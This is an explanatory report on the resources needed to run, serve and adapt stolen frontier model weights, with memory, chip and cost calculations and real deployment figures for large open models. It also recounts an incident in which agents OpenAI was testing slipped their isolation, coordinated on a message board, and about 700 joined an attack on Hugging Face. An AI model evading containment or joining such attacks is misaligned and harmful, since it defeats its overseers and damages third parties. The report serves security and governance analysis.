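# What it takes to run and adapt stolen frontier AI models, and who could do it

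## What a thief would hold, and what would still be missing

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Almost everything that makes one model better than another is in its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that the developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training to improve the output. The most capable current models, called frontier models, have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep their best models closed, which means they sell access to the output but keep the weights on their own or their partners' machines.

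The weights of a closed model are stored in a file that someone could copy. Researchers at RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how to prevent this. They treat the weights as the asset most worth guarding because the weights condense everything that went into training. They cite a training cost of $78 million and thousands of years of processor time for OpenAI's GPT-4, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the file would avoid all of that. According to RAND, the thief would then need only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the plan for how the weights are combined), and abuse from there on is "eminently feasible". Whether that is right depends a good deal on what the thief wants to do.

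### How a model runs

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens. To produce a reply, the software converts the user's text into tokens, multiplies them through successive layers of weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which is called inference. A thousand-token reply takes roughly a thousand rounds, and each round needs the weights.

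The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers let models spend more computing power on intermediate steps before the final answer. The gains have been largest on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. A thief would get this ability along with the weights, but would need more chip time for every question, because much of a reply may now be text that the user never reads.

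The chips are accelerators, most of them Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), which do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. They reach full speed only if the weights are in fast memory right beside the processor. Reading the weights from a disk for each token would make the model extremely slow. In a common format each weight takes up two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, more than any single accelerator can hold. The operator therefore has to spread the model over many chips with fast links between them. A model's minimum footprint is the smallest set of chips that can hold it and run it at a usable speed. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a set of chips produces for all its users together, and it limits how many copies of the model can work at the same time.

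Two techniques reduce the computing and memory needed. In a mixture of experts, the designers divide much of the model into blocks, and a small router picks a few blocks for each token. The computation uses only those active parameters, often a tenth of the total or less. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different blocks and so all of them must stay in memory. Quantisation reduces the memory needed by storing each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. At four bits instead of sixteen, the two terabytes above shrink to half a terabyte.

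### What the file holds and lacks

A weights file contains a long series of grids of numbers, usually with a name and a size for each. An open-weight release also includes the small files needed to turn those numbers into a working program, and the makers of popular free software often add support for a new model within days. Nobody publishes those files or adds that support for a closed model. How much a thief gets beyond the weights depends on the theft.

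The architecture is the most obvious gap and probably the easiest to fill. RAND's researchers point out that it is far smaller than the weights, many more employees need to know it, it can leave the building "in the mind of an engineer", and an outsider might infer it from the structure of the weights. The tokenizer, a table that matches pieces of text to the numbers the model works with, is also small, but without it the model's output is a string of integers. The inference code, which splits the model across chips and coordinates them, is a bigger gap. A laboratory may have written it for its own hardware, some of which, such as Google's in-house accelerators, would be hard for an outsider to get.

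A thief might also lack parts of the product built around the model. A company typically puts a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, in front of every conversation. It also connects the model to agent tools, the programs through which a model searches the web, runs code or edits files over many steps. Without these, a thief would have the same model but would need to build or borrow substitutes. The thief would still get the model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests, because it is part of the weights, but would escape the company's account checks, usage monitoring and filters outside the model.

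The last group matters only to someone who wants to change the model. It includes the training data, the training code and the environments for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it according to its scores. An environment might be a software project with a bug and a set of tests that check whether the model has fixed it. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from this sort of work, done after the initial training. A stolen file would contain the results of that work but not the means to repeat it. RAND's researchers observe that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so it is the least exclusive of the three.

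### Four levels of use

Running a model means getting output from it, as when one person starts it on rented chips and has it look for flaws in a program, one question at a time. RAND estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so ten million tokens, or about 7.5 million words, would cost under $50. (The same passage gives $0.0065 per word, which must mean per thousand words.) That price assumes that many customers keep the machines busy. A lone user has to pay for the smallest set of chips that can run the model, even while they sit idle.

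Serving a model means supporting many copies reliably, day after day. The software company Notion wanted open-weight models inside its product, and although the weights were free, it paid a specialist to serve them. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the specialist was Fireworks AI, a Californian company with more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks' daily volume has grown from 15 trillion tokens to more than 40 trillion, according to an announcement on the website of OTPP, the Ontario teachers' pension fund. Notion may have had the skill to do the job itself, but its choice suggests that the weights are a small part of what a working service requires.

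Adapting a model means changing its behaviour by further training. A bank might fine-tune a model by continuing its training on a modest set of new examples, so that it answers in the bank's own terms. A thief might want fluent output in a particular language, or compliance with requests that the developer had trained the model to refuse. Companies routinely adapt open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's select committee on China, lists customisation, cost and near-frontier performance among the reasons American firms adopt Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) cites three examples from the investigation: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. They used such models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. All three started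 from models that the developers intended for others to use, with the accompanying files in place.

The most ambitious level is extending the model, or making it more capable than the stolen version. A state-backed laboratory might build its own next model from the stolen weights. It would then need most of what the original developer needed, including training environments, experiments, and researchers who know which experiments are worth the chip time.

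A laboratory that already has a decent model of its own could take a cheaper route and train that model on the stolen one's output. This is called distillation, and it also happens without any theft of weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators it linked to Alibaba. At the peak there were nearly three million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Someone with the weights would need no accounts, and nobody could cut them off. The computing would be manageable too, at least for a company of Alibaba's size. If each exchange ran to 10,000 tokens, probably a generous guess, the whole campaign would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens, less than an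 hour of Fireworks' daily traffic. This comparison somewhat understates the computing needed, because much of that traffic presumably goes through models smaller than Claude.

Fewer people could use a stolen model at each successive level, for different reasons each time. Running it takes enough chips for one copy and a few people who can work out what the stolen file leaves out. Serving it takes more chips for each added copy, and staff to keep the service up around the clock. Adapting it takes experience in training models, which is a different skill from operating a finished one, and extending it takes something close to a frontier laboratory. RAND's two prerequisites are a good description of what running requires, but they cover very little of what extending requires. The harm also differs by level. A skilled intruder working alone may need only one copy, whereas a government hoping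 to catch up with a rival's whole industry would have to serve the model widely and then improve it.

### The public record

No public evidence shows how any of this would go with a closed frontier model. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. A theft could have gone unreported, because a company might not know it had lost its weights or might keep quiet about it, and the thief would have good reason to keep quiet too. Capable models have escaped their developers' control, including Meta's LLaMA and arguably a Mistral model that circulated as Miqu, but people outside those companies already had copies before the leaks.

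On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to get their models' weights, and for an account of the defences in place. The Reuters story by Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reports that few thefts of weights are known and that neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy replied immediately. Khanna's letters warned that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead at a click. The two warnings assume different levels of capability. A non-state group would have to be able to at least run the model, while the American lead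 would vanish at a click only if China could also serve the model at scale and keep pace with what the laboratories built next.

The cases officials have documented involve distillation. American agencies accused six China-based firms of large campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The House investigation, published on 20 November, attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. None of its five headline findings concerns stolen weights, though it has a classified annex.

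The nearest thing to a confirmed theft since then is the breach at Fireworks itself. The company found on 6 October that an intruder was using its internal credentials. Its first notice, as David (2026) recounts in *Fireworks AI Breach*, reported no evidence of access to customers' models. In its update of 9 November, the company conceded that for a limited set of accounts the intruder had reached secrets such as access keys, datasets and "incomplete model weights". If "incomplete" means that part of a file is missing, the copy is close to worthless; if it means a snapshot from an unfinished training run, the copy may well work, only less well than the final version. The Chinese report by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, interprets it as unfinished, and Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* omits the word. Fireworks' business is open models,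 so the weights were probably customers' versions of models whose originals anyone can download. Greig describes the attackers as a well-known and financially motivated group, and Fireworks says they belong to a trade in stolen access to models that other people run. None of these accounts mentions anyone using the weights.

There is no case to examine, so the evidence is indirect. The minimum memory and chips a model needs can be calculated from its size. Anyone can try running open-weight models as large as closed ones, and engineers have published what hardware they used and how fast it ran. Operators of large services have described the work needed to turn a model that runs into a reliable service. A few teams have retrained very large open models and reported their costs and failures. The leaks and the criminal market in model access indicate what outsiders do when they can get a capable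 model. Counts of accelerators by country and company give the maximum number of copies each could run. Expert judgement on who would gain from a theft is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, but the only one that addresses the question directly.

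## Estimates calculated from a model's size

RAND's 2024 estimate of the cost of inference, just under half a cent per thousand tokens (about $5 per million), is still the right order of magnitude. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), in July 2026 Grok 4.5 cost $2 per million tokens of input (the text a model reads) and $6 per million tokens of output, and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25.

Such prices depend on busy machines, which a lone thief would not have. With a single conversation, the chips spend most of each round waiting for the active weights to arrive from memory. One pass over the weights can serve a hundred conversations almost as quickly as one, so commercial services process many conversations together, a practice called batching. RAND's price is right for a busy service, but any estimate of how far off it is for anyone else has to start from the model's size.

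### How large closed models are

Most companies with closed models keep their parameter counts secret. RAND could cite only an outside estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes. Elon Musk has been more open. He told investors that Grok 5 would have six trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. In July 2026 he wrote that a two-trillion-parameter model was about to finish its initial training. Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, puts the model behind Grok 4.5 at 1.5 trillion. All the figures for Musk's models are the developer's own claims, but if they are right, Grok 4.5 is half the size of Grok 4, and a newer model may need less memory than an older one.

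*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of closed models from how many facts they know. A model has to store facts it cannot work out, such as the founding year of an obscure university, and each parameter holds only about two to four bits of them. Li, the chief scientist of a start-up called Pine AI, wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity and tested 93 open-weight models whose sizes are public, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. Every tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. The same trend gave estimates of about 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 and 1.6 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6.

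Li's 90% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, so GPT-5.5 could have anywhere from 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. The estimates above one trillion rest on only two open-weight models of that size. Models that decline to answer when unsure also score lower, which lowers their estimated size. Li gives this as the reason his estimate for Opus 4.8 is only 236 billion, about a seventh of his estimate for Opus 4.6, and he treats such estimates as lower bounds.

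Benjamin and Lawrence reran the first version of Li's analysis, which had estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and showed that the result depends heavily on the method. Li's code had raised negative scores to zero, which made small models look better than they were and so inflated the estimates for large ones. About a tenth of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence took the drop as evidence that the method was weak and did not claim to have found the true size. Li has since changed the scoring and removed 89 faulty questions, which gives a revised estimate of 4.7 trillion.

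Li estimates that Grok 3 and Grok 4 each have about two trillion parameters. As a rough check, Musk has put both at three trillion, which is well within Li's margin of error. Li also found that a model's total parameters predict its score much better than its active parameters do. This helps in estimating what a thief would need, because the total determines how much memory the model takes up. The number of active parameters, which has more to do with speed, remains a guess for every closed model.

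### A two-trillion-parameter example

Two trillion parameters is a reasonable size for a hypothetical stolen model, given these estimates. The other inputs below are assumptions, chosen as round numbers. The memory that the weights take up follows from a simple formula:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The weights of a model with two trillion parameters take up four terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, two terabytes if quantised to eight bits, and one terabyte if quantised to four. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of fast memory, the weights alone fill 20 chips at 16 bits, ten at eight bits and five at four bits.

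The chips also need working memory for each conversation, because the software stores intermediate results for every token so far instead of recomputing them in each round. The amount per token varies severalfold between architectures. At 100 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens, a normal length for an agent working through a long task, takes up ten gigabytes. A hundred such conversations take up a terabyte, half as much as the weights do at eight bits.

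Chips usually come in servers of eight. Two servers have 3.2 terabytes of memory, enough for the weights at eight bits and about 120 long conversations at once. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the two servers cost $48 an hour, or $1,152 a day, whether or not anyone is using them. The next section covers actual configurations and prices.

Speed is harder to calculate. If 100 billion of the parameters are active for each token, the chips have to read 100 gigabytes per round at eight bits. Sixteen chips that each read three terabytes a second could in theory do this 480 times a second. Real systems come nowhere near that for a single conversation, because the blocks that a token needs may be on only a few of the chips and the chips have to wait for one another. Assume 30 tokens a second for one conversation alone, and 20 a second each when a hundred run together. The cost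 of output is then:

cost per million tokens = hourly price of the chips ÷ tokens per hour × 1,000,000

| Conversations at once | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per hour, all together | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 108,000 | $444 |
| 10 | 28 | 1,008,000 | $48 |
| 100 | 20 | 7,200,000 | $6.67 |

The cost in the bottom row is close to RAND's $5 and to the price of Grok 4.5's output. A lone user pays 67 times as much per token on the same machines, even without ever pausing. Idle time raises the cost further, because the real price is the price at full load divided by the share of capacity in use. A service that uses a tenth of its capacity on average pays about $67 per million tokens instead of $6.67.

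The formula for copies uses the same throughput:

copies = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per copy

Chips that generate 2,000 tokens a second can run 100 copies at 20 tokens a second each. Agents spend some of their time waiting for programs to finish, so the same chips might be fast enough for 200. But 200 conversations of 10 gigabytes each would need 2 terabytes of working memory, and the example leaves only 1.2. Either speed or memory can be the limit, depending on how long the conversations get.

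These assumptions may well be pessimistic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest of Li's open-weight models, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and its developer's list price for a long agent run is much lower than the price in this example, as the next calculation shows. A skilled team could probably get several times the throughput assumed here. The gap between a busy service and a lone user would remain, because it comes from sharing the chips.

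### From tokens to tasks

A reply to one question, with 1,000 tokens of answer and 5,000 of intermediate reasoning, takes a lone user's machines 200 seconds and costs $2.67 in chip time. The same reply costs about four cents on a busy service. In practice, the lone user would pay for at least an hour and for the time it takes to load the model.

Agents use far more tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares the tokens agents used on software and hacking tasks with the time a skilled person would need. It estimates thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. These estimates are very rough. AISI's best-known long test is a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with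 a budget below 30 million tokens. That is 1.5 million tokens per human hour, or 60 million for a 40-hour week, far short of a billion. The token counts also come from the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, so a thief should expect to use more.

Most of these tokens are text that the model has read before, because each time an agent issues a command and reads the result, the count includes the whole history again. Keeping that history in working memory avoids most of the repeated computation, and companies charge much less for the repeated text. A run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. If output cost $25 per million tokens, as it does for Opus 4.8, $85 would buy at most 3.4 million tokens of output, so more than 96% of the run must have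 been input. At Opus 4.8's full input price, that much input would have cost over $480, so most of it must have been discounted.

In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley calls $12,500 a ceiling on the cost of a 100-million-token attempt by Claude Mythos Preview. A commentator had calculated that figure by charging every token at the model's output price of $125 per million. Mythos cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.8, for both input and output, so a Mythos attempt with the same mix of input and output tokens as AISI's Opus runs would have cost roughly $425.

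If one token in a hundred is new output, in line with these bills, a 100-million-token attempt produces a million new tokens. Generating them on the hypothetical stolen model would take a lone operator about nine hours and cost $444, ignoring the time the model spends reading input and waiting for other programs. Ten attempts run at once would cost about $480 in total, because the hardware can process them in a batch. AISI found that Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the simulated attack, succeeded in three of ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. At that success rate, running ten attempts at once on the stolen model would cost about $160 per completed attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real target would presumably take more attempts.

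At full load, the same 100-million-token run costs $6.67 in the example. AISI estimates $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro at its developer's prices, and $46 for GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. AISI did not buy the service from DeepSeek itself, and DeepSeek may run its model more efficiently than the example assumes or sell below cost. Either way, a model with well over a trillion parameters can be cheap to run if its chips stay busy.

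At 1.5 million tokens per human hour, an eight-hour day of agent work uses 12 million tokens, which would cost about $10 at the prices AISI paid for Opus. The lone operator's machines would take a little over an hour to generate the output, at a cost of about $55. The actual cost could be several times higher, because this estimate leaves out time spent reading input and waiting.

The largest recorded operation by AI agents is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to exchange messages. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI agents, studied the transcripts and counted about 1,200 agents on the shared message board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,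 2026). Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, and OpenAI withheld some of the exact quantities.

Running 1,200 copies at once would take twelve of the two-server sets in the example, or 192 chips, at $576 an hour, or about $69,000 for five days. This probably overstates what the agents needed, since they started in batches and many stopped early on 12 July. But it may understate what they used, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments these 1,200 came from, and the size of the internal model behind most of them is not public. For comparison, METR used API credits worth about $400,000 at list prices just to analyse the incident with other AI agents.

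A group with a budget of tens of thousands of dollars could therefore afford the chips for an operation of that size, if it could rent 192 of them and get the model to run across them. An individual could afford the chips for one operator with a few agents.

### Harms that need no frontier model

Many digital crimes need far less computing than this. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) simulated AI-generated disinformation campaigns, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images. Puri based the scale of each campaign on a historical case and broke it down into pieces of text, images and audio. He measured the computing needed for each kind of piece on an older data-centre chip, Nvidia's V100, then ran many simulations that varied the uncertain quantities, such as message length or model size. Ten V100s, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand,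 provided more computing than the upper estimate for every campaign. A single chip or a powerful desktop computer could handle much of the estimated range for each campaign.

Puri considered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and he acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that such models are good enough for all of these campaigns. If they are, a criminal has no reason to steal a model a hundred times the size for them, because suitable small ones are free to download. Stolen frontier weights would then be valuable only for tasks that small models still fail at, such as long attacks on networks. Puri expects small models to be good enough for the campaigns soon if they aren't already. In his data, the model size needed for a given benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year, although benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to usefulness.

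### Ord's argument that the thief still pays the largest cost

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, February 2025) argued that stolen weights might become less valuable over time. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, was responding to reports that bigger training runs were producing smaller gains. OpenAI had also just shown that its model o1 did better at difficult mathematics when it used more computing on each question. Ord asked what would follow if most future progress came from this extra computing, which he calls inference at deployment.

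Ord assumes that training stops growing at about the scale of GPT-4, while the computing spent on each answer (inference) grows a hundredfold. By his rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference is worth about as much as a fivefold increase in training, so a hundredfold increase is worth about a 25-fold increase in training. The stolen file does not contain this gain, so it saves the thief only the cost of training a model like GPT-4. Ord cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, that this cost was falling about fourfold a year. The thief must still pay for inference, as the owner does. Anyone using the model on the scale of a leading company would spend far more on inference than the original training had cost, so theft would save them only the smaller part of the total.

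With a hundredfold increase in inference, the sixteen chips that ran a hundred copies in the example would run only one. Ord makes the same point about the owner. Chips that could have run millions of copies of a new model would run one per cent as many.

Ord's October 2025 technical report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, is more cautious than the February essay. It adds the word "somewhat" to the heading about reducing the value of securing weights, and it moves the assumed plateau in training from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Most importantly, it makes an exception for a thief who wants very good performance on a few tasks, such as finding information that would help with chemical or biological weapons, because that thief can use a lot of computing on each question. Ord adds that more models would then be good enough for the purpose, which makes the misuse easier but also gives the thief less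 reason to steal the very best model.

The exception is broad. RAND puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million. At $69,000 each, a thief could mount more than 1,100 operations on the scale of the Hugging Face attack before the chips cost as much as the training, and newer models presumably cost more to train. Ord's argument does hold for a large commercial service. If one per cent of the 40 trillion tokens that Fireworks processes each day were output from the hypothetical model, the service would need about 37,000 chips, which would cost about $2.7 million a day and pass $78 million within a month. The argument therefore applies to a government or company that wants to serve a stolen model to a whole economy, but hardly at all to a spy agency or criminal group that wants to use it against particular targets.

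Some tests support the assumption that capability comes from inference. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on hacking tasks by about the same amount. Around 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run with the 50-million limit cost only about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. But AISI also found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget on a set of medical questions, and it suspects that extra computing helps mainly where an agent can check its own work.

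The same tests weaken Ord's conclusion, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model managed tasks of about 40 minutes and the current frontier model about two hours. With 50 million, they managed about four hours and 14 hours. A rough interpolation between the frontier model's two figures suggests that it would reach four hours with about seven million tokens, a seventh of what the weaker model needed. A thief still has to pay for inference, but better weights make it cheaper for a given task, so the theft also saves part of the inference costs.

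Puri notes that GPT-4's output cost $120 per million tokens in early 2023 and that GPT-4.1, a comparable model on many benchmarks, later cost about a fifteenth as much. GPT-4.1 came out two years after GPT-4, so the price fell by a little under fourfold a year, similar to the rate Ord gives for training. Lower prices let more people, including thieves, afford large token budgets. But someone running a stolen model benefits only from cheaper chips and better inference software. The rest of the decline comes from smaller models that match the performance of older, larger ones, and a stolen model stays the same size. After a year or two, a free open-weight model may do the same work on fewer chips.

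How fast a stolen model goes out of date depends on the task. Li found almost no improvement over nearly three years in how much open-weight models know for their size, although their reasoning became much more efficient. Benjamin and Lawrence doubted much of his analysis, but this result held up in every check they tried. A stolen model with trillions of parameters might therefore keep its advantage in obscure technical knowledge longer than in programming or mathematics.

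The largest gap in Ord's argument about theft is that it covers only inference at deployment. He also describes a future in which developers use the extra inference during training instead, which would put the gains in the weights. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. The original network chose strong moves by searching thousands of possible continuations, and the developers then trained it to predict the moves the search would choose. The improved network played better even without searching, and could then search again from that stronger starting point. Anyone who copied it would have received the results of all that computing without having to do it.

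Developers already work partly in this way. In his October report, Ord mentions suggestions that OpenAI trained its o3 model on the output of many runs of o1, and that xAI used about as much computing for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for its initial training. He thinks Grok 4 gained little from it and describes reinforcement learning on frontier models as extremely inefficient. A thief would still get whatever gain there was, and the inefficiency makes the theft worse for the developer, who paid more for each improvement that the thief can copy for nothing.

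## Hardware used to run the largest public models

The two-trillion-parameter example relied on assumed chips, speeds and prices. Engineers have run smaller and larger open-weight models and published what they used, so the example can be compared with real figures.

Three Chinese models show the range of sizes among the largest public models. Kimi K2, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about one trillion parameters, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, and Kimi K3, Moonshot's successor to K2, has 2.8 trillion. K3 is the closest match for a stolen frontier model. Moonshot published its weights on 27 July 2026, and by the company's own tests it was near the best closed models of that summer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card released with the weights, reports a score of 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, against 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0% for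 Claude Fable 5. The gap was wider on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, where K3 scored 43.5% without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3%.

### The smallest sets of chips

For someone running a stolen model, the chips differ mainly in memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, the H200 has 141, the B200 has 192 and the B300 has 288. The GB200 and GB300 are similar to the B200 and B300, but Nvidia sells them in racks of 72 with fast links between all the chips. AMD's MI355X has as much memory as the B300.

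| Model | Parameters, total and active | Size of the weights | Smallest sets of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion, 32 billion | About 0.5 TB at four bits (calculated) | Eight H200s (calculated); eight small L20s plus ordinary server memory (reported) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion | At least 0.8 TB (calculated) | Eight B200s (calculated) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | 1.56 TB (measured) | Eight B300s, GB300s or MI355Xs; sixteen B200s or H200s; thirty-two H100s (all reported) |

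K2's parameter counts come from Featherless, a company that hosts open models. V4 Pro's come from *DeepSeek V4 Pro* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that specialises in chips. DeepSeek stores most of V4 Pro's parameters at four bits each and the rest mainly at eight, so the model's weights take up at least 0.8 terabytes.

K3 is slightly too large for a standard server of eight B200s, which has 1,536 gigabytes of memory. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the file at 1,561 gigabytes in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). Eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves about 740 for conversations and everything else. *Kimi K3 Is Here*, from the developers of the free model-serving program vLLM, says K3 "barely" fits on eight B300s and users of B200s or GB200s need at least sixteen. AMD (2026) validated a set of eight MI355Xs, and vLLM's deployment recipe, *Kimi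 K3* (2026), describes two servers of H200s. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) independently confirms that the model fits on one B300 server but not on one B200 server.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, as Moonshot's model card states. Nearly every layer has 896 blocks, or experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. Each expert has about 33 million parameters, based on the dimensions in K3's published configuration, which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists on a separate reference page. Sixteen experts in each of 92 layers therefore come to 49 billion parameters. The other 55 billion are in parts of the model that every token passes through, such as the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. Multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896 gives only 50 billion because it treats all of the model's parameters as if they were in experts.

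The same split explains the size of the file. Moonshot stores the experts' parameters, about 2.72 trillion in total, at four bits each plus a shared scaling factor for every 32 parameters, which takes 1.45 terabytes. The remaining 55 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, add 0.11 terabytes, for a total of 1.56 terabytes.

Hyperstack's 32 H100s have plenty of memory, about 2.7 terabytes by the company's count. Hyperstack used 32 chips because its method divides every layer evenly among them, and K3's dimensions allow an even division by at most 32. Sixteen H100s would have too little memory, and Hyperstack says adding a fifth server to its four would not help. The 32-chip limit comes more from the method than from the model. The cloud company Lambda and SemiAnalysis both split K3 across two B200 servers by giving each server half of the layers.

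Much cheaper machines can run these models, but slowly. Moonshot's deployment guide for Kimi K2.6, a later version of K2, describes a machine with two ordinary server processors and eight L20s, which are modest data-centre chips with 48 gigabytes of memory each. The chips hold only part of the model, and the server's main memory holds the rest. Moonshot reports that the machine produced 24.5 tokens of output a second in total across 48 conversations at once. That is about half a token a second for each conversation, so a thousand-token answer would take more than half an hour.

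### What the chips cost

Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for the 32 H100s at its interruptible rate, which let it reclaim the machines at any time. That is about $1,500 a day, or $560,000 for a year of continuous use. The uninterrupted rate was $80 an hour, or about $700,000 a year. Hyperstack's engineers took about 52 minutes to set up a working copy of K3 from scratch, at a cost of about $55. Downloading the weights onto all four servers took 32 of those minutes. The engineers followed a published recipe for this exact set of chips, which a thief with a closed model would not have.

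Rental prices include the seller's margin. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* estimates what each chip costs a very large cloud company to own: $1.17 an hour for an H100, $1.22 for an H200, $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. Estimates of this kind normally spread the purchase price, networking, electricity and data-centre space over the life of the equipment. The estimated ownership costs for sets of chips that can hold K3 are as follows.

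| Set of chips | Per hour | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s | $18 | $434 | $158,000 |
| 16 H200s | $20 | $468 | $171,000 |
| 16 B200s | $28 | $664 | $242,000 |
| 32 H100s | $37 | $899 | $328,000 |

The newest chips are the cheapest way to hold a model this large, even though each one costs about twice as much as an H100. Hyperstack rented out H100s for 1.7 to 2.1 times the cost of owning them. At the same markup, eight B300s would rent for $31 to $39 an hour, less than the $48 assumed for the sixteen chips in the two-trillion-parameter example.

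Buying the equipment makes sense only for someone who would use it for years. At the large company's cost, eight B300s come to about $630,000 over four years, and a small buyer would pay more. Electricity is a minor part of that, about $12,000 a year if the server draws 14 kilowatts and power costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour. A single server also needs no fast network to other servers, which saves money and trouble. A criminal group might care more about access than price, because B300s are harder to rent. When Hyperstack published its test in late July, it was still advertising B300s as coming in August, with private clusters due in the last quarter of the year.

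### From a minimum set to an efficient service

A set of chips that can hold the model may still be far too slow. The cloud companies and software developers that tested K3 got very different speeds. The costs in this table are SemiAnalysis' figures for owning the hardware, divided by the output, so renting would cost roughly twice as much.

| Chips | Conversations at once | Output tokens per second, all together | Output tokens per second per chip | Cost per million output tokens |
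|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s (Hyperstack) | 1 | 5.8 | 0.2 | $1,793 |
| 32 H100s (Hyperstack) | 4 | 14 | 0.4 | $743 |
| 16 B200s (Lambda) | 32 | 298 | 19 | $26 |
| 8 GB300s (vLLM) | 1 | 111 | 14 | $46 |
| 8 GB300s, speculative decoding (vLLM) | 1 | 331 | 41 | $16 |

Interested parties ran all of these tests, and the workloads differ. Lambda's figure includes the time spent reading about 8,000 tokens of input for every 2,000 of output. Even so, the top and bottom rows differ by more than a hundredfold, for the same weights and a single user.

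Speculative decoding, which accounts for the last row, uses a small model to predict several tokens ahead. The large model then checks these predictions in one round and keeps those that fit its own, so a round often yields three or four tokens instead of one. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* reports that in a similar test, the technique raised the speed for one user of SGLang, another free serving program, from about 113 to 423 tokens a second. The small model must be trained to imitate the large one. Both software teams trained their own for K3, and a thief would have to do the same.

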